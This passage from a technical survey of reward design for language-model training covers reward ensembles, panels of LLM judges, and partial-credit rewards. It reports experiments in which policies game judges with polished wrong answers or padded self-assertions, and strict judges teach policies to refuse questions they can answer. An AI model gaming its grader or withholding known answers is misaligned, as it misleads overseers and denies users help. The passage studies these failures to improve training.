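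The likely reason is that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty far from the preference data. Suppose five reward models have learned to give high scores to summaries above a minimum length, and their minimums range from 25 to 30 words. Their scores differ for a summary of 27 words, but all five give a high score to one of 300 words, even if the preference data contained nothing that long. Models with the same architecture and training are likely to extend a pattern in the same direction beyond the range of the data.

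Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that other ways of estimating uncertainty, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, have the same weakness. They recommend methods that explicitly measure how far an output is from the preference data.

### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles could practically eliminate over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they only reduce it. The diversity of the ensembles can't explain the difference, because the members of each ensemble in Coste and colleagues' study differed only in fine-tuning, and Eisenstein and colleagues found this to be the weaker kind of ensemble.

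The labels are a more likely explanation. In the first study, the same gold model labelled the training data and graded the results. If it scored long answers higher, that counted as correct, so the reward models could not learn a bias from their labels that the gold reward would penalise. The added noise was random, so it did not consistently favour any feature. Models trained on such labels may still make mistakes, but many of these will depend on the random seed, and an ensemble can reduce them. If human labellers share a bias, however, every member of the ensemble learns it.

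The preference data also matched the policy's outputs more closely in the first study. The pairs came from the same fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from, so the reward models were trained on similar outputs. The human preference data in the second study came largely from other models, which made errors on unfamiliar outputs more likely.

Coste and colleagues mainly checked whether the gold reward fell. Eisenstein and colleagues also used an outside judge and checked the outputs for features that every ensemble member rewarded. A fall in gold reward can't reveal an error that the gold model shares, so Eisenstein and colleagues were better able to find the limits of ensembles. Their labels more closely resemble real preference data, which makes their findings the safer guide for developers.

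### Letting disagreement set the KL penalty

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and found that they gave very different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, because preference training leaves each model's zero point undetermined. The researchers treated it as uncertainty and used it to adjust the KL penalty for each output. If $\sigma^2(x,y)$ is the variance of the members' scores, training maximises the average of

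$$\bar r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The policy can move freely towards outputs whose scores are certain but pays heavily for moving towards outputs whose scores are not.

In a simulation with three possible answers, ordinary optimisation ended with a policy worse than the starting one 39% of the time. Taking the variance into account reduced this to 0.15%. Banerjee and colleagues also trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each method, using the ten reward models as an ensemble, and found that the gold reward varied less across policies with the variance-aware method. They acknowledge that the ordinary method may earn more reward when the reward estimates are accurate.

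Their theory assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent noise, which rules out shared errors. If all the ensemble members overrate lists by about the same amount, the variance is small and so is the penalty for producing more lists. The method could therefore weaken the KL penalty where the ensemble gives no protection, while an ordinary KL penalty would at least slow the shift toward lists.

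*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Model size and initialisation had the largest effect on accuracy and calibration, and most earlier work could have done better with other design choices. This fits the earlier evidence that the starting model matters more than variation in fine-tuning.

### Cheaper ways to combine reward models

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one. Developers can reduce this by letting the members share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three small output layers on one language model with 1.3 billion parameters, so that each response received three scores with little more memory and computation than a single reward model needs. In PPO training, this shared ensemble led to less over-optimisation than a single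 reward model and reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models.

Another option is to freeze the language model and train a separate low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters, for each ensemble member. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such ensembles vary only in fine-tuning. The same is true of output layers that share a language model, since they all depend on the same internal representation of the text. If that representation hardly distinguishes a sound argument from a confident one, none of the output layers can easily correct it.

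Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the reward models' parameters instead of their scores. If $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_M$ are the parameters of $M$ reward models, the combined model has parameters

$$\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

and costs no more to run than a single one. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would usually produce nonsense. It works here because all the members start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough that the models between them are also accurate. To add some variety, the researchers changed the learning rate, the dropout rate and the order of the data, and started the members from different checkpoints of one fine-tuning run.

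In a summarisation experiment, a policy trained on the averaged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging more models raised the gold reward and delayed its collapse, but did not prevent it from collapsing. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging parameters also handles wrong labels better than averaging scores. Each run memorises wrong labels in its own way, and averaging the parameters weakens whatever the runs don't share. By the same argument, averaging would keep a bias that every run has learned. The method also requires every run to start from the same model, so it can't use the more helpful diversity that comes from separate pretraining.

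Fu and Xue (2026) create diversity inside one reward model with *UMM-RM*, a method first proposed in 2025. They copy parts of the model's network into eight "experts". One is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token. After training the model on preferences, they merge the experts into a single ordinary reward model, giving the always-active expert a weight of 75%.

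On a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, versions with four or six active routed experts generally reached a higher gold reward than score ensembles of four models or a WARM average of three. The gold reward still declined after its peak, and the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to evaluate. The reward models were also weak. On one set of human helpfulness preferences, the best merged model was 57.6% accurate and the ordinary one 44.6%, which is worse than guessing. Fu and Xue note that both score ensembles and WARM can remain vulnerable when their members share biases.

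### An audit of every subset of five reward models

Comparing one reward model with one ensemble can be misleading, because the ensemble may just contain a better model. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab avoided this by testing all 31 non-empty subsets of five reward models from three families. Every subset scored the same answers to school mathematics problems, up to 32 per problem, generated by a language model with 360 million parameters. They independently checked whether each answer exactly matched the correct one, so a reward model's preference for a particular style could not affect the check.

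With all five members, the chosen answer's score overstated its quality by 0.107 less than with a single model (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. The share of chosen answers that were correct rose by only 0.028 (0.003 to 0.058). An ensemble can remove much of the inflation in a score without choosing many more correct answers, because lowering the scores of wrong answers improves the choice only if a correct answer then ranks first.

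The gain from averaging the reward models was small. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer to choose from. Choosing by the mean score of all five reward models gave a correct answer for 12 of those 44, compared with 9 for the best single model, which was selected on separate data.

None of the other rules was reliably better than the mean. The minimum, the variance penalty and a weighting based on the members' estimated errors each picked 13 correct answers, one more than the mean did. With so few successes, the audit could not have detected a moderate difference between the rules, but it suggests that a more elaborate rule is unlikely to bring a large benefit when the members stay the same.

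The audit covered one kind of task and one small model, which answered correctly only about 3% of the time. It tested selection among finished answers and did not train a policy, so it can't show whether the ensemble would keep reducing overstatement as a policy learned to exploit the ensemble.

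## Panels of language-model judges as the reward

A panel of language-model judges can combine models from different developers, which differ from one another far more than the models with different pretraining seeds that Eisenstein and colleagues compared. The judges' errors can still overlap heavily, even though this variety should help an ensemble. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

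A panel of judges could fail to remove an error that its members share. It could also give false assurance, because developers trust an output more when several judges accept it. Finally, training against a panel could produce a worse policy than training against a single judge.

### Wrong answers that three families of judge accept

Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics by self-play. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the judge's reward caused the inflated pass rate.

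The wrong answers that the judge accepted after self-play were mostly short, tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a similar example from another experiment. The policy correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gives the total as 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepts the answer.

Zhou then had judges from two other model families grade the same answers, and formed a panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges did.

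| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after | Right answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| All three must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 63.8% |

These figures come from the most conservative of three seeds. On average over the three, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after self-play.

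The panel was hardly better than the Llama judge alone. Adding the other two judges lowered the acceptance rate by 1.6 percentage points for wrong answers and 1.2 for right ones. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 24% of wrong answers before self-play and 47% after. The judges' errors therefore already overlapped before training, and training mainly made each judge easier to fool. After self-play, about 23% of the answers that all three judges accepted were correct, compared with 20% of all answers, so unanimous acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

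Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, by making the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. This matters because accuracy limits the possible inflation. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy and $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)\rho_0 - a\rho_1 \leq 1-a$$

When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of questions, and the gap after self-play was only 0.09.

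The panel was more useful in a test on programming problems that involved no training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters solved about 30% of the problems, and three judges unanimously accepted 16% of its wrong programs. That was 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent, but lower than the 26% accepted by the strictest single judge.

### Why no voting rule escapes a shared preference

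Zhou also proves a theorem about judges that respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let $s$ be the plausibility of a wrong answer and $q_i(s)$ the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. The theorem assumes that $q_i(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises, and that the judges' verdicts are independent once $s$ is fixed. It covers every monotone voting rule, meaning that an extra vote to accept never changes the panel's decision from accept to reject. Majority and unanimity are both monotone. If the rule also accepts whenever all the judges do, the panel's probability of accepting, $h(s)$, never falls as $s$ rises, and

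$$h(s) \geq \prod_i q_i(s)$$

To prove this, we give each judge a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1, and the judge accepts if $U_i \leq q_i(s)$. Raising $s$ can then only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can't make a monotone panel switch to rejecting. The product is the probability that every judge accepts, and the panel accepts whenever they all do.

Suppose three judges each independently accept a clumsy wrong answer with probability 0.2 and a polished one with probability 0.9. If half the wrong answers are polished, a unanimous panel accepts 37% of them and a majority panel accepts 54%. If training makes every wrong answer polished, these rates rise to 73% and 97%.

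The crucial assumption is that the same quality makes a wrong answer more acceptable to every judge. Zhou did not measure plausibility, so the evidence for this is indirect. The judges' acceptances of wrong answers were correlated at 0.29 to 0.38, but this could also be because some questions were harder than others. Better evidence is that self-play against the Qwen judge alone also made the Llama and Gemma judges accept more wrong answers. The Llama judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by only 8.8 points, compared with 25.5 for the Qwen judge, so the two only partly share this preference.

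A unanimous panel can't accept more wrong answers from a given set than its strictest member would, so the theorem does not show that a panel is worse than a single judge. If one member never accepts more than 10% of wrong answers, however plausible they are, the panel never does either.

### Training against the panel

In the experiments above, the policy had trained only against its own judge. Zhou instead rewarded an answer only when all three judges accepted it. The policy learned to write wrong answers that met this standard. The panel accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%, and accuracy did not improve. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge not used in the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

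In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the answer key. In a much longer run, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had started to pad its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

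The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging logarithms is fairly cautious, because one low probability reduces the reward considerably. If three evaluators put the chance of a correct answer at 99% and the fourth at 1%, the result is equivalent to 31%, while averaging the probabilities would give about 75%. The policy still found templates that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the training questions kept accuracy stable, and doing so on 1% prevented most of the decline.

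The choice of judge may matter more than the number of judges. Wang trained a policy with half a billion parameters against single judges from three developers, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At first, the judges accepted 16% to 28% of wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 30% |
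| OLMo-2-7B | 89% | 21% |

The policy's accuracy was 33% before training. Even training on the answer key did not clearly improve this small policy, so the important difference between the judges is how much accuracy the policy lost. Wang did not test panels, but replacing the weakest of these judges with the strongest would have prevented a loss of 12 points.

### Judges that answer first

Zhou found a remedy that needs only one judge: the judge writes down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accepts only if the two match. With this method, a Qwen judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could see the policy's answer throughout, and a Llama judge accepted 3.5%. Only telling the Qwen judge to recompute the solution before scoring it did not help much, as the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers in a test on 128 questions.

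If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems that the policy gets wrong:

$$\rho_0 \leq 1 - \text{judge's accuracy on those problems}$$

Zhou puts this limit at about 7%, because the judge solved 93% of the problems. The rate of 72% therefore shows that the answer in front of the judge influenced its verdict even when it was told to recompute.

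Zhou also used an independent judge as the reward, this time hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. Over three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics barely changed.

A judge of this kind grades against its own answers, so it has to be able to solve the problems. Zhou tested this by having judges select the best of 16 programs and measuring how far the judges' pass rate exceeded the true one. Answering first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, which rules out essays and most advice. If the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistakes, the judge will mark the policy's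 errors as correct.

### Right answers that five judges reject

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied the opposite error. Yue and Vance trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. At their default settings, most of the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies rarely learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold for accepting an answer. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

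Such a strict grader has to reject many right answers. If a share $p$ of the answers is right and the grader accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least $1 - A/p$ of the right ones. The Llama policy gets 83% of its answers right, so the grader must reject at least 58% of those. Which right answers it rejects depends on its biases, and these judges were especially uncertain about the capitals of former states. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the right capital for the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was about 98%.

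Yue and Vance also combined five judges from different developers into a panel that accepted an answer if at least three of them did. They again set the thresholds so that the panel accepted 35% of answers. After training, the Qwen and Llama policies refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known, on questions that were not in the training set. They refused to name only 14% and 4% of the capitals of present-day states. The policies still knew most of the answers they withheld. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policies correctly named 82% and 93% of the capitals they had refused to name.

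This loss came from very few verdicts. Among the 750 training questions, each policy answered only twelve about former-state capitals correctly, and the panel rejected eleven and ten of these answers. To isolate their effect, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve:

| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | Former-state capitals refused by Qwen | Refused by Llama |
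|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 31% |
| 4 | 41% | 85% |
| 8 | 81% | 91% |
| 12 | 76% | 97% |

When a judge rejects a right answer, "I don't know" earns half a point more than that answer, so training makes the policy more likely to refuse. The policy can recognise questions about former states, so it can learn to refuse all of them. It keeps answering questions about present-day states because those answers are accepted. An error about a single answer gives the policy no such pattern to generalise. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy usually memorised it for that question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

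The loss doesn't show up in accuracy or abstention rates because strict judges change which answers a policy withholds but hardly change how many. Policies trained with single judges at the 35% setting withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions. Policies trained with the answer key plus random rejections withheld 26.6 at the same abstention rate. If questions about former-state capitals made up 2% of a test, refusing all of them would add at most two percentage points to the abstention rate, and fewer refusals elsewhere could offset that. Developers would find the problem only by counting refusals separately for each kind of question.

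A majority vote does not help because the judges doubt the same answers. Yue and Vance compared four of the judges on the dataset that included the capitals. When one rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The panel was better than its members at separating right from wrong answers overall, but this did not stop it from rejecting right answers about the capitals of former states.

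Replacing the judges with the policy's own earlier answers worked better. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question and used the most common one as the key if at least 20 samples agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, this gave nearly the same true reward as the real answer key, and the policies refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. As with a judge that answers first, the accepted answer is fixed before grading. Developers still need some labelled questions to choose how many samples must agree, because an overconfident model can repeat the same wrong answer.

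### When agreement misleads developers

Afrin and Shihab proved that the members' scores can't reveal an error they all share. A judge from outside the reward may share it too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that reason before grading also received increasingly high scores from a separate gold judge. Gupta and Joshi describe this as hacking that had moved to the gold judge, since it overrated the policies' outputs too. A developer relying on the two judges' agreement would have concluded that the policies had improved.

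Judges can also agree because they follow the same incomplete instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a single judge with a rubric and used a panel of three stronger judges from different developers only to check the results. With a weak training judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria at first and 65% later. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel therefore exposed many of the weak judge's errors.

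But the panel used the same rubric as the training judge, so it could not detect problems the rubric left out. Gupta and Joshi found that even when the stronger judge was used for training, judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

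### Is a panel worse than a single judge?

In theory, a panel can be worse than a single judge, as in the earlier example of the padded answer. To show that this happens in practice, researchers would have to train the same policy against the panel and against each member, then compare the true rewards.

Yue and Vance's results come closest to such a test. The table compares the panel with four of its five members at the same strictness. The excess is the difference in refusal rates between former and present-day states, minus the same difference when rejections are random and the abstention rate is similar.

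| Grader | Refused by Qwen | Refused by Llama | Excess, Qwen | Excess, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of five | 85% | 95% | 46 points | 37 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 82% | 98% | 61 points | 50 points |
| Mistral-Nemo | 64% | 94% | 31 points | 36 points |
| Gemma-4 | 56% | 91% | 36 points | 48 points |
| OLMo-2 | 53% | 89% | 36 points | 41 points |

The Qwen policy refused more questions about the capitals of former states with the panel than with any of the four single judges, whose average refusal rate was 64%. But the panel's excess was within the range of the single judges for both policies. The blind spot remained with the panel, but there is no clear sign that the panel made it worse.

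A less strict panel might do less harm than a single judge. Yue and Vance loosened the panel until it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did when set to accept half of all answers. The panel then rejected two of the twelve right answers for one policy and four for the other, while the single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train policies with this looser panel, but policies trained with single judges that rejected two or fewer of the twelve lost at most 12% of the category.

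In Zhou's experiments, the panel's result also falls between those of its members. On the 128 test questions, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was 0.61 with the policy's own judge and 0.40 with the Llama judge. The panel's error rates imply a gap of about 0.45, if accuracy stayed near its starting value of 0.30. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the policy collapsed with four evaluators much as it did with one. The evidence therefore supports the first two claims, that panels fail to remove shared errors and that their agreement can mislead developers. No experiment here shows that training with a panel led to lower accuracy than training with its individual members would have.

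Panels may still make wrong answers harder to detect. The share of wrong answers that Qwen3-14B accepted rose by 29 percentage points after training against the panel, but by 20 after training against the policy's own judge. These figures come from different sets of test questions, so the comparison is rough. If the difference is real, a policy trained against a panel is no less accurate, but the judge that developers use to evaluate it is more likely to accept its wrong answers.

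## Partial credit: when it teaches and when learning stops halfway

Partial credit takes different forms for different tasks. For code, it is usually the share of unit tests that the program passes. If a problem has $K$ tests, and $s_k(y)$ is 1 when program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 otherwise, the pass-rate reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y)$$

For prompts with several instructions, partial credit is the share of instructions that the reply follows, sometimes with some instructions weighted more than others. An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 only when the reply follows every instruction. *When Instructions Change* (2026) uses this kind of partial credit for long conversations and subtracts a penalty when a reply still follows an instruction that the user has withdrawn. For mathematics, developers can give credit for intermediate steps by having a judge look for milestones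 in the solution, or by estimating how much each step improves the chance of a right answer.

Not all developers use partial credit. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the late stages of training, includes prompts with two to six checkable instructions and grades each reply as pass or fail.

The argument for partial credit has three premises:

1. Fully correct outputs are too rare for the policy to learn from.
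2. Partly correct outputs lie on the way to fully correct ones, so learning to produce them brings the policy closer to full success.
3. The policy can't earn the credit more cheaply, without making progress on the task.

If the third premise is false, the policy can game the partial credit. A policy that doesn't game the credit may still gain little from it if either of the first two premises is false.

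### How GRPO treats a half-right answer

Suppose a prompt contains an easy and a hard instruction, and the policy writes eight replies. One follows both instructions, five follow only the easy one, and two follow neither. The first three rows of the table show the advantages GRPO gives these replies. The last two rows show a second group, in which six replies follow the easy instruction and none follows both.

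| Replies | Half a point per instruction | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First group: both instructions (1 reply) | +1.88 | +2.65 |
| First group: easy one only (5) | +0.21 | −0.38 |
| First group: neither (2) | −1.46 | −0.38 |
| Second group: easy one only (6) | +0.58 | 0 |
| Second group: neither (2) | −1.73 | 0 |

In the first group, both rewards favour the fully correct reply, but partial credit also reinforces the five half-right replies, whose advantages add up to +1.04, while the all-or-nothing reward discourages them. In the second group, the all-or-nothing reward gives no signal, and partial credit pushes the policy only towards the half-right answer. If 5% of the policy's replies are fully correct, about two thirds of groups of eight contain none, so most updates would be of the second kind.

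Making the partial credit smaller solves only part of the problem. If each instruction earned 0.1 points and following both earned 1, the half-right replies in the first group would have an advantage of −0.28, close to their advantage under all-or-nothing scoring. But the advantages in the second group would still be +0.58 and −1.73, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change of scale. An algorithm that skips this division, such as RLOO, would keep these advantages small.

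Partial credit stops pushing the policy towards half-right replies once the policy has learned the easy instruction. If seven replies earn half a point and one earns a full point, their advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as under the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit therefore does lasting harm only if fully correct replies have become too rare by then for the policy to sample them.

### How rare is too rare?

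Full success becomes rarer as prompts contain more instructions. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) tested prompts with one to six instructions. An untrained model followed every instruction less than 10% of the time once there were four. After GRPO training, it still did so only about 12% of the time with five.

A success rate of 10% may still be high enough, however, because about 57% of groups of eight outputs would contain at least one success. At a 1% success rate, only about 8% of such groups would, although increasing the group size to 96 would raise that to about 62%. Whether the first premise holds therefore depends on both the task and how many outputs the developer can sample.

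Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured the effect of the starting rate with a simple task. They rewarded language models only for producing one particular film quotation.

| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After all-or-nothing training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
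| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These models differ in more than their starting rates, so the researchers also raised the rate within each model by fine-tuning it on the quotation. The fine-tuned models started at between 8% and 43%, and all of them reached at least 92%. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, started at 14% and reached 98.7%.

Clay and colleagues also tested a form of partial credit based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the quotation. This brought the original Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. The fine-tuned version, which already produced the quotation fairly often, did worse with partial credit than with the all-or-nothing reward. They suggest that near misses received almost as much reward as the exact words, so training did little to correct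 them.

### Learning only the easier instruction

In April 2026, Shang and colleagues compared the two rewards on pairs of instructions from IFBench, a benchmark that *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced. For each pair, they added both instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. One pair required the response to start with a verb and to use words whose first letters run through the alphabet in order. Another required exactly 13 numbers and a new line for every word. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, giving either half a point for each instruction followed or one point only for following both.

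When the untrained policy followed one instruction noticeably more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the policy followed the two instructions about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work well. The researchers found the same pattern with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

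The all-or-nothing reward was much less reliable than it appears in this comparison. In the Qwen experiment, it taught both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When full success was rare at first, the result depended on whether the policy happened to sample enough fully correct replies early. Fixing the random seed didn't remove this variation, because the hardware's calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. A developer would therefore have to weigh the risk of learning only one instruction with partial credit against the risk of learning neither with the all-or-nothing reward.

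With some other pairs of instructions, the policy learned both quickly under partial credit, even though one had started out much easier. One pair asked for every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. Another asked for an opening verb and the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50. The all-or-nothing reward also worked for one of the pairs but failed to teach the other. Shang and colleagues note that such failures often occur when the starting rate of full success is close to zero.

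These experiments show that both outcomes are possible, but not how common each is, because the researchers tried several pairs and reported those they considered representative. They also measured only whether replies followed the two added instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* found that training on such instructions can make a model worse at the main task in the prompt, and neither reward design would detect this.

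### Why the gap between the instructions matters

A small calculation shows how partial credit can neglect the harder instruction. Suppose a policy follows the easy instruction with probability $p$ and the hard one with probability $q$, independently, and a separate logit controls each. The average reward is $(p+q)/2$ under partial credit and $pq$ under the all-or-nothing reward. Differentiating with respect to the hard instruction's logit gives the push on it:

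$$\text{partial credit: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,q(1-q), \qquad \text{all-or-nothing: } p\,q(1-q)$$

The all-or-nothing reward therefore pushes harder on the hard instruction when the policy follows the easy one more than half the time. GRPO changes these figures by dividing by each group's standard deviation. The table gives the average push per group for $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.02$.

| Instruction | Partial credit, groups of 8 | All-or-nothing, groups of 8 | Partial credit, groups of 96 | All-or-nothing, groups of 96 |
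|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.44 | 0.012 | 0.47 | 0.035 |
| Hard | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.087 |

Partial credit pushes the model toward following the easy instruction at least 12 times as strongly as toward following the hard one. The all-or-nothing reward pushes it toward the hard one about 2.5 times as strongly as toward the easy one, because failed replies usually miss the hard instruction. But the all-or-nothing reward teaches the hard instruction faster than partial credit only when many replies are sampled per prompt. In groups of eight, the two rewards push the model toward the hard instruction about equally. Shang and colleagues sampled 96 replies per prompt for Qwen3-1.7B, a group size that favoured the all-or-nothing reward, so their result may not carry over to developers who sample eight.

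In this calculation, partial credit delays learning the hard instruction but never makes it harder to learn, since each instruction has its own logit. A policy gets stuck for longer if learning the easy instruction also makes fully correct replies rarer. A reply whose words run through the alphabet is very different from an ordinary reply that starts with a verb, so reinforcing ordinary replies could make the alphabetical one rarer. Shang and colleagues' theorem about mediocre outputs covers this situation. A reply with many punctuation marks can include seven names without much change, which may be why the policy learned both instructions in that pair with partial credit.

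### Is a program that passes more tests closer to correct?

The number of tests a program passes can be a poor measure of how much work remains, so the second premise can fail for code even though it seems plausible. Suppose one program solves a problem correctly but prints an extra line, so it fails every test. Another tries every combination, so it passes all the tests with small inputs but runs out of time on the rest. Only the second program earns credit, although it needs a new algorithm and the first needs a one-line correction.

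*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on competition-style problems, training each policy for 768 steps with 16 programs per problem. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all tests and the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 programs did.

| Policy and algorithm | Single program, all-or-nothing | Single program, pass rate | Best of 16, all-or-nothing | Best of 16, pass rate |
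|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The pass-rate reward gave no reliable gain for single programs and was about two points worse on the best of 16 in every case. Two points is about eight of the 403 test problems, so the evidence that the pass-rate reward does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. With the DeepSeek policy and GRPO, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training but later lost its lead. Policies trained with the two rewards also learned to solve nearly the same problems, with matching results on 97% of the training set.

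Li and colleagues found the cause in the updates, which often pointed in unhelpful directions. When no program in a group passed every test, the updates from partly correct programs tended to cancel out, leaving little overall movement towards a correct solution. A lack of signal was not the cause, since 77.5% of the groups whose programs earned different rewards contained at least three different pass rates.

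In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified another problem: most tests are easy. They measured how often programs written by Qwen3-8B passed each test in a large collection of problems, and counted a test as easy if over 80% of the programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy before training. A program can then beat the group average by passing a few more easy tests, without making progress on the hard ones.

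Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones. Program A passes all the easy tests and neither hard one, for a pass rate of 0.9. Program B passes both hard tests but fails four easy ones because of a small bug, for a pass rate of 0.8. A gets the higher pass-rate reward, although B may contain the idea that the problem requires.

Wang and colleagues correct for this by giving each test the weight

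$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_k}}{\hat N(\rho_k)+\delta}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the share of current programs that pass test $k$, and $\hat N(\rho_k)$ estimates how many tests are about equally hard. The number $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight hard tests get, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If programs pass the easy tests 90% of the time and the hard ones 10%, then with $\alpha = 1$ program A earns about 0.41 and program B about 1.22. The method also gives a separate reward for passing the whole suite. It beat all-or-nothing rewards and learned reward models by up to 8.8 percentage points, while the plain pass rate did worse than the all-or-nothing reward.

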